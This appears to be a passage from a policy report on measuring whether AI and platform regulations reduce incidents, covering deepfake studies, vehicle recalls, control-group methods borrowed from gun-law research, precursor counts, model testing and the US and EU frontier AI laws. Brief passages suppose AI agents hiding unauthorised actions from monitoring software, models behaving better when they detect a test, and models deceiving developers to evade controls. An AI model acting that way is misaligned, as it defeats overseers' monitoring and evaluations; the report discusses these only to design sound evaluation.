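The TikTok result is the main evidence for the first half of that conclusion, and it rests on very few incidents. The database recorded about 0.2 deepfake incidents a month until mid-2020 and about 0.3 a month over the next 20 months, so a three-month window contains at most one incident on average. Three values on each side can give a p-value of 0.002 only if the values within each window are very close together. Even without the correction, they would typically have to lie within about 0.3 standard deviations of their average. Consecutive months with no incidents would produce such close values, because their scores differ only through small changes in the prediction.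 A short run of zeros would then count as very precise evidence in the t-test.

The timing is also a problem, because the paper's own algorithm places the drop in July 2020, a month before TikTok's update. Abraham and colleagues label the months that followed "COVID-era suppression". Across that break, the average number of recorded incidents rose slightly, from 0.2 to 0.3 a month. The measure fell because the model predicted more incidents than before.

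The rise after Facebook's challenge, a contest to build software that detects deepfakes, is almost exactly as large as the later fall after TikTok's update. One or two incidents in early 2020, followed by a return to normal, could produce both results. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the challenge led people to discover more ways of misusing deepfakes, but offer no direct evidence. Facebook also banned deepfakes in January 2020, in the middle of the rise, so anyone who counts the fall after TikTok's update as evidence that platform rules work would have to count this rise as evidence that they don't.

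A t-test also ignores autocorrelation. If ρ is 0.5, it understates the variance of each three-month average by a factor of about three. Abraham and colleagues used the autocorrelation to choose the length of the window, but this doesn't make the months within it independent.

The later tests have more data. In 2024 a three-month window contained about 20 deepfake incidents, enough to detect a 50% drop a little under half the time, if incidents followed a Poisson distribution and the evaluator tested only one event. The result for the EU AI Act has a different problem. The test used 1 August 2024, when the Act entered into force, but the Act's first prohibitions didn't apply until February 2025. The three-month window ended before companies had to comply, so the test could detect an effect only if they prepared early, and its result doesn't show that the Act's rules failed.

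Abraham and colleagues also grouped the events into four waves and compared the six months before each wave with the six months after. The measure rose by 1.00 standard deviations after the first wave, in January 2020, and by 1.12 after the second, in January 2022. Both rises were significant, but the researchers acknowledge that both are consistent with an upward trend that had already begun. The measure did not change significantly after the last two waves.

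Their general caveats are sound. They describe the work as exploratory, say that the database shows patterns of reporting rather than true incident rates, and ask readers to treat the tests of deepfake events as descriptive. But they also write that early platform policy "did work" and that international frameworks have failed, and neither conclusion is justified given those caveats.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

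*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* is a better-designed study of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro studied three websites for 23 weeks after the House of Representatives passed the act on 28 April 2025. The deepfake site MrDeepfakes shut down a week after the vote, so they treated the vote and the shutdown as one event.

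They estimated how active each deepfake section would have been without the law by using other pornographic sections of the same site, weighted so that their combined activity matched the deepfake section's over time before the bill passed. To test whether a gap between actual and estimated activity could be due to chance, they repeated the analysis on each of the other sections as if the law had targeted it. The p-value is the share of sections, including the real target, with a result at least as extreme as the real target's.

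| Section | Average weekly gap in posts | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 0.167 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure moved activity between sites instead of reducing it. The evidence is strongest for Website A, where both posts and new contributors rose. Activity there began to increase before the bill passed, so they repeated the analysis with a start date of 16 March, a British compliance deadline. They found a similar gap of 763 posts a week over 29 weeks.

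The 4chan result is weaker. Its p-value is 0.100, which Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark as significant because it is the lowest the test can produce with only ten sections to compare. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, so part of the gap could reflect differences in how quickly sections recovered. On Website B, users choose their own labels, and some may have switched from "celebrities" to "AI-generated" without posting any more than before.

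This study has thousands of posts, so its main weaknesses are confounding and timing rather than statistical power. It cannot separate the effect of the bill from that of the shutdown of MrDeepfakes. The president signed the law on 19 May 2025, and platforms then had a year to set up a removal process, but the data end in September 2025. The results are good evidence that the prospect of a law did not stop people from posting on these sites, but they do not show what the removal duty achieved once it applied.

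### Recalls and software fixes

Regulators also make simpler before-and-after checks when a company repairs a faulty system. In the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly and illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. Austin ISD, the city's school district, complained to Waymo that it had recorded 19 violations, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that software updates had fixed the problem.

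Waymo then told federal regulators on 10 December that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for another software update, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The violations continued, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports a total of 24, the latest on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

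That makes ten violations between the November assurance and 12 January. If school was in session for about seven of those weeks, the earlier average of 1.5 a week would have produced 10.5 violations. The count shows no improvement, but with so few violations, the true rate could have halved or risen by about three quarters. A claim that the problem had been solved is easier to test, because even one further violation would disprove it.

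The district's police also compared Waymo with human drivers. About 98% of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. The comparison is partly unfair because the same software drives Waymo's whole fleet and may pass far more school buses than any one person. The number of violations per school bus encountered would be more informative.

Regulators can also check a remedy by testing it directly, as happened after Tesla recalled its Autopilot driver-assistance system in December 2023. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, later opened an inquiry into whether the recall had been adequate, covering about 2.03 million vehicles. It listed 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software, but that figure can't show whether the crash rate fell without the number of crashes and miles driven before and after the update. NHTSA also tested the software and told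 Tesla in a letter that, with the camera obscured, it could not find any difference in when the car began to warn the driver before and after the update. Such a test doesn't require any crashes, but it shows only whether one part of the remedy changed the car's behaviour.

### Compliance scores and projections

Some research on AI incidents measures compliance with rules rather than the rules' effects. Mumtaz and colleagues searched reports of 480 incidents for signs that companies had met duties in the EU AI Act and two other frameworks. In 77.1% of cases, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the Act requires. This doesn't show that the Act failed to prevent incidents, because its monitoring duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, and many of the incidents happened before the Act existed.

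They also found signs of at least partial compliance in 87.5% of the incidents that companies detected themselves, compared with 5.3% of the others. They suggest that internal monitoring may improve compliance, but warn that well-run companies may be more likely both to monitor and to comply. They also counted how an incident was detected as one of the signs of compliance, so part of the difference comes from the scoring itself.

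Projections can also be mistaken for evidence. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, used the OECD's monitor to project worldwide AI incidents and hazards to 2030. Monthly counts had risen from about 20 in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024. From these figures, they drew three scenarios:

| Scenario | Monthly incidents and hazards by 2030 |
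|---|---|
| Unchecked adoption of AI | More than 2,500 |
| Regulation slows growth | About 1,000 |
| Strong regulatory oversight | Possibly below the 2024 level |

Cebrian and colleagues extended past counts along different paths and paired each path with an assumption about regulation. They did not use data on any law's effects, so the gap between the first and last rows is not an estimate of what regulation can achieve.

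A later fall in the count would not confirm the optimistic scenario either. In 2026, Stanford HAI reported a monthly average of 326 incidents from the same monitor, far below the 2024 peak in Cebrian and colleagues' count. But their count also included hazards, so the difference may come from the definition and not from regulation.

The same paper contains one comparison that is closer to a real test. Cebrian and colleagues used a collection of more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safeguards, from December 2022 to December 2023. In June 2023, OpenAI updated ChatGPT in a way that made such prompts harder to use. The number of new prompts then fell, while the projected trend without the update kept rising. This is a short interrupted time series, with only about six months on each side of the update. People may have posted fewer prompts because the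 old ones stopped working, or because they lost interest or moved to places the collection did not cover. Cebrian and colleagues also treat the update, which was one company's technical change, as similar to regulation, but a law would first have to persuade or force a company to make such a change.

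## Would a comparison group or a different outcome give a better answer?

A comparison group can remove the effect of events that coincide with a law and affect everyone, such as the release of a powerful new model. It also adds noise, because incidents in the comparison group vary by chance too. A more frequent outcome, such as near misses, gives far more statistical power, but it is informative only if the law reduces harm by reducing that outcome. Frontier AI has few good comparison groups, so evaluators will probably learn more from frequent outcomes and randomly assigned inspections.

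### What a control removes and what it adds

Suppose a state records 60 incidents in the year before a law and 60 in the year after it. A neighbouring state without the law records 60 and then 120, because a new kind of AI agent came into wide use in both states. The first state's rate ratio is 1, so the law seems to have done nothing. Dividing it by the neighbour's ratio gives

(60/60)/(120/60) = 0.5.

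If incidents would have doubled in both states, the law halved them.

All four counts vary by chance, so the standard error of the logarithm is now

√(1/60 + 1/60 + 1/60 + 1/120) = 0.24,

compared with 0.18 for the first state alone. The 95% interval for the law's effect runs from 0.31 to 0.80. The control made the estimate less precise, but it removed a much larger error.

With few incidents, the noise added by a comparison group can outweigh its benefit. The state with 6 incidents in 36 months and 1 in the next 12 had an approximate interval of 0.06 to 4.2. If a neighbouring state recorded 6 and 2 incidents over the same periods, its rate did not change. Using it as the comparison group leaves the estimate at 0.5 but widens the interval to between 0.04 and 7.1.

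A control is worth adding roughly when shared events would otherwise change the rate by more than the error the control adds. A control with c0 incidents before the law and c1 after it adds an error of about √(1/c0 + 1/c1) to the logarithm of the rate ratio. For counts of 6 and 2, this error is 0.82, or a factor of 2.3, so the control helps only if shared events would otherwise have multiplied or divided the rate by more than 2.3. A control with 60 incidents in each period helps if shared events changed the rate by more than about 20%.

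A control with as many incidents as the state under study doubles the variance of the estimate when nothing else changes. Detecting a halving of incidents then takes about 92 expected incidents per period in each place, instead of 46. A control with ten times as many incidents adds only a tenth to the variance, so a large control is better if it is equally suitable.

### Three ways to use a control

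Difference-in-differences takes the change in incidents in the place with the law and subtracts the change in the control. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that both places would have changed by the same amount without the law. The estimate depends on whether that amount is a number of incidents or a percentage. If incidents rise from 10 to 20 in the state with the law and from 30 to 50 in the control, the first state added 10 fewer incidents than the control, so the law seems to have prevented 10. But the control's incidents grew by 67%, and the same growth would have given the first state about 16.7 incidents instead of 20, so on a percentage scale the law seems to have raised incidents by 20%.

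A controlled interrupted time series also projects each place's earlier trend. *The use of controls in interrupted time series studies* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2018) explains that the place's own past supplies the counterfactual, and the control helps reveal other events around the law's date. The two places can therefore have different levels of incidents. The design assumes that every outside event affected both trends in the same way. The paper cites several studies in which the design gave results comparable to those of randomised trials. However, the design needs a lot of data. Estimating trends in two places of equal size and detecting a halving of incidents takes about 370 expected incidents per period in each place.

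Even a good comparison group cannot show how a law worked. Some Canadian provinces required cyclists to wear helmets and others did not, but comparing their head injuries does not tell us whether any drop came from helmets protecting cyclists or from fewer people cycling. Similarly, an AI law could reduce incidents by making agents safer or by keeping useful agents off the market.

Synthetic control, which resembles the method of the TAKE IT DOWN Act study, builds a comparison from several places at once. An algorithm weights them so that their average matches the place with the law before it took effect. Here is an invented example in which two states each get a weight of one half:

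| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4, after the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| State B | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
| Average of A and B | 12 | 22 | 32 | 42 |
| State with the law | 12 | 22 | 32 | 30 |

The law appears to have prevented 12 of 42 incidents, or 29%. This estimate assumes that a combination of other states that matched the state before the law would have kept matching it afterwards. Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues (2022) add in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* that the match should cover a long series of earlier outcomes and that no other relevant policy should begin during the study.

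One review covered 17 studies of gun laws. One of these compared Australia with a weighted combination of other countries, drawn from a pool of 28, and found that the 1996 gun buyback reduced homicides but not suicides. Sixteen of the 17 studies repeated the analysis on each comparison place, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act study did on each section of a site. With 19 comparison places, the lowest possible p-value from this test is 1/20, so a study with fewer can't reach the 5% level. Hardly any AI law will have 19 comparable places without such a law. When incidents are also rare, an algorithm that matches a series such as 0, 1, 0, 2 is mostly matching random variation, so the match won't continue after the law.

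### Mass homicides in Canada

A control can also be a different outcome in the same place. Canada's gun laws are national, so no province could serve as a comparison. *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada* (Langmann, 2023) therefore compared shootings that killed at least three people with mass homicides by other means, such as knives and fire. Anything that makes people more violent should affect both, whereas a gun law should mainly affect the shootings. From 1974 to 2020 there were 144 mass homicides by firearm and 163 by other means.

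Langmann tested the laws that took effect around 1980, 1994 and 2001, and found no fall in mass shootings relative to other mass homicides after any of them. The only significant result was that, after 1980, the trend in shootings rose by 57% a year relative to the trend in other mass homicides (interval 2% to 141%). That comparison has only six years of data from before the law. Both kinds of killing declined by about 3% a year over the whole period, so a relative rise of 57% a year cannot have lasted long. The main results include 24 ratios, and about one would be significant by chance even if no law had any effect.

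The 1994 law restricted magazines and prohibited most military-style rifles. The estimated level ratio was 0.36, with an interval of 0.06 to 2.25, which looks like a 64% fall with a huge margin of error. But the printed equation multiplies the change in trend by the year, not by the time since the law. If Langmann counted years from 1974, the ratio describes the gap between the fitted lines at the start of the record, the same trap as in the original smoking-ban tutorial. Moving it to the law's date, with the reported trend ratio of 1.03, gives

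0.36 × 1.03^20 = 0.65,

or a 35% fall, still with a wide margin of error.

Langmann acknowledges that small numbers are the study's main limitation but argues that it would have detected an effective law. In his sensitivity tests, 1.5 fewer shootings a year after 1994 would have been statistically significant, but that is about half the average of roughly three a year. The study would also miss a true effect exactly at the threshold of significance about half the time. Even a simple comparison without trends, with the 307 killings split evenly before and after a law, has 80% power only for a fall of about 47% or more. The study is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

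The law can also affect the control. If a gun law led some killers to use knives instead, the control series would rise and the law would look more effective than it was. Langmann included terms for changes in the control series to account for this, but small numbers make those terms imprecise too. Smart, Schell and colleagues (2020), in *Impact on Nonfirearm Deaths of Firearm Laws Affecting Firearm Deaths*, reviewed studies of 18 classes of gun policy to see whether such shifts occur. For AI, people who lose access to a regulated model might switch to an unregulated one, so an evaluator should report total incidents as well as the difference between the two groups.

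### When fifty states are not enough

Researchers who study American gun laws have many more comparison groups, and they still disagree. *Justify your model*, by Schell, Morral and colleagues, lists seven published estimates of the effect on murder of right-to-carry laws, which make it easier to carry a gun in public. The rate ratios range from 0.95 to 1.07, although the studies used similar or identical data. One study's interval runs from 0.99 to 1.00 and another's from 1.03 to 1.09, so at least one must be misleading.

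Schell, Griffin and Morral (2018), in *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths*, tested more than 100 methods for estimating a law's effect. They took real data on gun deaths in every state from 1979 to 2014 and assigned imaginary laws to 3, 15 or 35 randomly chosen states on random dates. Some of these laws had no effect. For others, they altered the data as if the law, applied nationally, would cause or prevent 1,000 deaths a year, about 3% of the total. They tested the methods on 5,000 data sets for each combination of settings.

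A standard difference-in-differences model found a significant effect for 62% of the laws that did nothing. Such a model ignores autocorrelation, which is strong in yearly gun deaths. The usual correction for this, called clustering, reduced false alarms to 20% on average, still four times the intended rate. The best model predicts each year's deaths partly from the previous year's, and looks for a shift only when the law changes. These are the results for laws that take full effect immediately:

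| States with the law | False alarms, standard model with clustering | False alarms, best model | Power, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 4% | 8% |
| 15 | 17% | 4% | 27% |
| 35 | 16% | 4% | 50% |

When three states had a law that took five years to reach its full effect, 18% of the best model's significant results had the wrong sign. Other models did worse, with up to 37%. Schell and colleagues suggest testing for significance only after about 20 states have adopted a law, and see little value in any analysis before three have. They recommend Bayesian methods. The same group later applied such methods to data from 1979 to 2019 in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024).

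These error rates won't carry over exactly to AI incidents, because the simulations used large annual counts that change slowly and laws with small effects. An AI law might prevent a larger share of incidents, but from a much smaller total. The difficulty of having only three states with a law does carry over, since only three American states have passed frontier AI laws. The best model estimates a change at a particular time, so moving the law's date by one year can produce a completely different estimate. This is a problem for AI laws because nobody knows exactly when developers began to respond.

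### Why frontier AI has few controls

Because developers release the same models almost everywhere, a model that becomes safer to comply with California's law also becomes safer for people in Texas. Lopez Bernal and colleagues call this contamination. Suppose a law cuts incidents by 50% in the state that passed it and by 40% elsewhere. Compared with another state, the rate ratio is

0.5/0.6 = 0.83,

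so the law appears to have prevented only 17% of incidents. If the safer model reached every state in full, the law would appear to have had no effect, even though it had halved incidents across the country.

Comparing companies is difficult too. Frontier developers differ in their products, customers and safety practices, and there are so few of them that one popular launch could change a group's average more than any law would. Incidents at different companies are also related, because developers copy one another's methods and attackers try the same tricks on every model.

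Other jurisdictions are adopting similar duties at about the same time. A state without a law might be a useful control for a year and then pass its own. Even before that, a developer preparing for several laws may introduce one set of practices that satisfies all of them. The evaluator could then estimate at most the laws' combined effect.

### Thresholds and staggered dates

Frontier AI laws apply only above certain thresholds, such as a set amount of computing power used to train a model. If many models were near a threshold, an evaluator could compare those just above it with those just below, which should be similar except for whether the law applies. But there are too few frontier models for this comparison, and developers can deliberately keep a model below the threshold.

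A looser comparison uses all the smaller models as a control group. Suppose incidents fall from 40 to 30 for covered models and rise from 20 to 25 for the others, while use changes similarly in both groups. The ratio of the two changes is (30/40)/(25/20) = 0.6, with an interval of about 0.28 to 1.28. This suggests a benefit but is also compatible with no effect. The comparison also assumes that, without the regulation, incidents in both groups would have changed by the same proportion. That is doubtful if users give the hardest and riskiest tasks to the largest models.

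If several places adopt a law at different times and incidents fall after each adoption, an unrelated event is a less likely explanation. Suppose an unrelated fall of that size happens in one quarter out of ten, and the places are independent. Falls would then follow three laws in a row by chance only once in a thousand times. But AI laws bind the same companies, so the places aren't independent. A company that changes its practices for the first law may have little left to change for the second, so the second law would seem to have no effect.

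Staggered laws can also mislead the standard calculation, which may use places that already have a law as controls. Suppose two states start with 100 incidents a year. The first passes a law that prevents 20 incidents in its first year and 40 in its second. The second passes the same law a year later:

| | Before either law | First law in force | Both laws in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 100 | 80 | 60 |
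| Second state | 100 | 100 | 80 |

Between the last two columns, incidents fall by 20 in both states. An evaluator who uses the first state as the control for the second would conclude that the second law had no effect. *Statistical methods to estimate the impact of gun policy on gun violence* (2024) shows how to adapt difference-in-differences and synthetic control to cases where states adopt a law at different times, using right-to-carry laws as an example. The safest controls are places that have not yet adopted the law, but these run out as more places adopt it.

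### Assigning inspections at random

A legislature can hardly apply a law to companies at random, so the strongest practical alternative is for a regulator to choose at random which companies to inspect. Without randomisation, inspectors usually visit workplaces that have just had accidents or complaints, so regression to the mean can make a useless visit look effective. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that even studies that match inspected workplaces with similar uninspected ones can be highly inaccurate.

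The Californian study of 409 randomly inspected workplaces avoided this problem. Levine and colleagues used inspections from 1996 to 2006 at single-site firms in hazardous industries, and matched each inspected firm with a control from the same industry and region. Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year (confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and 26% lower injury costs. The reduction lasted at least five years. The study found no sign that inspections put firms out of business, as 4.4% of inspected firms had not survived to 2006, compared with 5.6% of controls.

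Levine and colleagues also avoided a reporting problem that evaluators of AI regulation will face. Inspectors often find that a firm's injury log is incomplete and order the firm to keep better records, so injuries can appear to rise after a visit. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after regulators fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Levine and colleagues therefore counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, because inspections gave firms no new reason to record those claims differently. Evaluators of AI regulation could look for a source outside developers' reports, such as insurance claims.

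Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each randomly assigned federal inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, also a 9% reduction. They estimate that regulators could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where inspections would help most.

These studies measure how an inspection affects the inspected firm. They don't measure what firms do because they fear an inspection, or the effect of rules that firms would follow without being inspected. If safety rules had already prevented most injuries everywhere, inspections might add little even though the rules were very effective.

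For frontier AI, the main obstacle is again the number of companies. If a regulator randomly picks three of six developers for a detailed audit, there are 20 possible groups of three. Even if the audited developers have the three best results, the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 5%. With two audits among five developers, the p-value could never be lower than 10%. A 9% effect would be undetectable anyway, because the earlier formula requires about 1,700 expected events in each group.

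The regulator would do better to randomise something more numerous. It could audit a random half of the hundreds of companies that deploy AI agents, or randomly choose which products to test each quarter. If an audit leads a developer to fix its underlying model, every product that uses the model improves, including unaudited ones, so the comparison will understate the benefit. This matters less for audits of how companies supervise their agents, because each company has its own procedures.

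### Counting events that come before harm

An evaluator can also count precursors, events that can lead to harm but usually don't. On an offshore platform, gas has to escape before it can explode, so British regulators collect reports of accidental releases. The 1988 Piper Alpha explosion, which killed 167 people, began with a leak. In AI, a precursor might be an agent's attempt to delete a company's files without permission, even if a human stops it.

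Here is how long an evaluator would need before and after a law to detect a halving, using the requirement of 46 expected events per period and some invented frequencies:

| Event | Events a year without the law | Time needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.01 | 4,600 years |
| Harmful incident | 2 | 23 years |
| Near miss that a human stops | 100 | About 5½ months |
| Unauthorised action in an agent's logs | 5,000 | About 3 days |

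The last figure is too optimistic, because a single software flaw could cause thousands of unauthorised actions in the same week. A few days would also be too short to separate a law's effect from that of an ordinary product update. Still, measuring frequent events can make an otherwise impossible study feasible.

Expected harm depends on two things:

expected harm = number of precursors × chance that each one leads to harm.

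A count of precursors measures how often they occur, but not how likely each one is to cause an accident. Suppose a platform has 90 small gas leaks a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an explosion, and 10 large leaks, each with a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of explosions is 0.009 + 0.1 = 0.109 a year. If a law eliminates all the small leaks, the number of leaks falls by 90%, but the expected number of explosions falls by only about 8%.

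The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with this through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how likely each event at a nuclear plant was to lead to reactor core damage, given what had already failed. An event counts as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million. Adding up these probabilities, instead of counting events, gives the most dangerous events the most weight.

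This brings back part of the original problem. In the gas example, the 10 large leaks account for 92% of the risk, so an accurate estimate depends on the number of large leaks, and detecting a halving of that number takes almost five years on each side. The weights are also hard to estimate for AI. Engineers know which pumps and valves stand between a fault and a damaged reactor, but nobody has a comparable model of how a deceptive answer from an AI system could lead to a catastrophe.

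### When a substitute is valid

For a change in a substitute outcome to show that a law reduced harm, the substitute must be a step on the way to the harm, and the law must reduce harm by making that step less frequent. The chance that each remaining event leads to harm must also stay about the same, and events must be as likely to be recorded as before.

Medicine has a well-known example of how a substitute outcome can fail. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict a higher risk of death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a large randomised trial that began in the 1980s, found that some of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths. The drugs also affected the heart in a way that measuring irregular beats did not capture.

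A law can also work without changing the substitute outcome. If it requires developers to shut down a misbehaving agent quickly, unauthorised actions may be as common as before but do less damage. An evaluator who counted only those actions would conclude that a useful law had failed.

The opposite error, in which recorded actions fall but harm rises, is more worrying. Suppose developers train their agents to avoid actions that monitoring software flags, and some agents learn to hide those actions instead. Recorded unauthorised actions fall from 1,000 to 500, but the chance that each one causes serious harm rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400, because humans stop fewer of them in time. The expected number of serious harms from recorded actions then rises from 1 to 1.25, and the hidden actions add more.

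Measures of compliance, such as how many developers report incidents on time, are quick to collect but measure harm less directly. For example, Medical Xpress (2012) describes a RAND study of California's requirement that employers run a workplace injury-prevention programme. After inspectors cited employers for breaking specific parts of the requirement, injuries fell by 20%, or about one injury a year at a workplace with 100 employees. But the study found no evidence that the statewide workplace death rate fell after the requirement began.

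Many employers were apparently unaware of the requirement or not deterred by the penalties, which could explain both findings. Deaths are also much rarer than injuries, so a real reduction in deaths would be harder to detect. Because inspectors did not choose these workplaces at random, some of the 20% may be regression to the mean.

Certification can mislead in a similar way. Members of a voluntary US workplace safety programme have injury rates far below their industry's average, but Levine points out that membership requires a below-average rate. If 100 firms with average rates adopt a useless safety method, some of their rates will fall by chance. If only those firms can join, the members will appear to have improved because of the method. Comparing certified AI developers with others would have the same flaw if certification required a good incident record.

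### Testing the models directly

Evaluators can also generate events to count by giving an AI model the same kind of simulated task many times and recording how often it does something its instructions forbid. They then know exactly how many opportunities the model had, and they don't rely on anyone to report incidents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% of runs with an old model to 5% with a new one, they need about 435 runs of each model. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, they need about 4,700 runs of each.

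If developers keep their old models, an evaluator can run these tests on models from before the law. This provides a pre-law baseline with exactly the same measurement, which no incident database can offer. The evaluator can also repeat the tests as often as necessary.

More runs make the comparison between two models precise, but they don't show that the law caused the difference. Newer models might follow instructions better anyway. For the effect of a law, the sample size is closer to the number of independently developed models than to the number of runs. Suppose models' true rates of unauthorised action vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the law. With five models from before the law and five from after it, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

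√(4²/5 + 4²/5) = 2.5 percentage points,

even with unlimited runs. A real fall from 10% to 5% would then be significant less than half of the time. If several of the models come from the same developer, there is even less independent evidence.

Companies may also improve the measure without reducing the risk. A developer that knows the test can train its model on similar tasks, and a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use may behave better in tests. Regulators could make such training less effective by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them regularly. If the rate of unauthorised actions falls from 10% to 1% in published scenarios but only to 9% in new ones, most of the apparent improvement comes from preparation for the test. Secret scenarios won't expose a model that behaves better whenever it detects a test, so evaluators should also check whether models that do better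 in tests take fewer unauthorised actions per hour of real use.

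## What could be known about the frontier AI laws, and when?

If about ten comparable incidents a year would happen without California's law, official reports under the law could show by January 2029 whether it has halved that number. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes a reliable baseline, which nobody has yet. The first serious incidents of 2026 also fell outside the law's definition of a reportable incident, and several laws imposing similar duties on the same companies take effect within three years of one another. Regulators could still make a useful evaluation much more likely by settling definitions and collecting a few missing figures early.

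### Four laws for the same companies

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law applies to frontier developers, which its full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with revenues above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the office a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

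A catastrophic risk means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a death or injury results.
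- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law and moved enforcement to 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) requires large developers to publish a risk plan and comply with it, as California's law does.

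Illinois followed with SB 315. The state's Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) repeats California's thresholds and four kinds of incident almost word for word. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't need a published risk plan or a yearly independent audit until 2028.

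The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the act has required developers of such models to test them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against attack and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

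| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Risk-management duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
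| First public incident report | January 2027 | January 2028 | By January 2029 | None scheduled |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the state laws cover effectively every major frontier developer in the world. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. This broad coverage leaves no untreated group of developers for comparison.

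The starting dates are also too close together for an evaluator to use timing to separate the laws' effects. At ten incidents a year, about four would happen between the EU's first duties and SB 53, and about six between SB 53 and the start of EU enforcement. Detecting a halving of the incident rate would take 46 per period.

### What the official counts will leave out

California's first count is due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed by early August 2026 and gives a due date every January through 2038. If each report contains one total, researchers will have twelve yearly counts by then, none from before the law.

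Each report will give anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents that officials have reviewed since the previous report. Incidents will therefore be counted in the year officials review them, not the year they happen. A backlog could move incidents from one year's total to the next, and outside researchers could not correct for this because the individual incident reports are exempt from public-records requests.

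The first Illinois report could also mislead evaluators if its count covers two years. Developers must report incidents from January 2027, but the state doesn't have to publish a count until January 2029. An evaluator who mistook a two-year count for one year's total would conclude that incidents had halved the next year, even if the rate had stayed the same.

The states also differ in what triggers a report and how soon it is due. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes this rule as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a reasonable belief is enough, and the deadline is 72 hours. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same deadline for Illinois. Suppose ten incidents happen, and developers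 reasonably suspect five more that turn out to be false alarms. California would receive 10 reports and New York 15, although the danger is the same.

Adding the states' figures together would be worse, because a developer may have to report the same incident to all three states. Nobody could match the anonymised entries afterwards, so three reports could describe one incident or three separate ones.

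All three laws let developers comply through an equivalent federal reporting system if state officials designate one. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, but California and Illinois would not, so their counts could drop to almost zero on the day developers switched systems.

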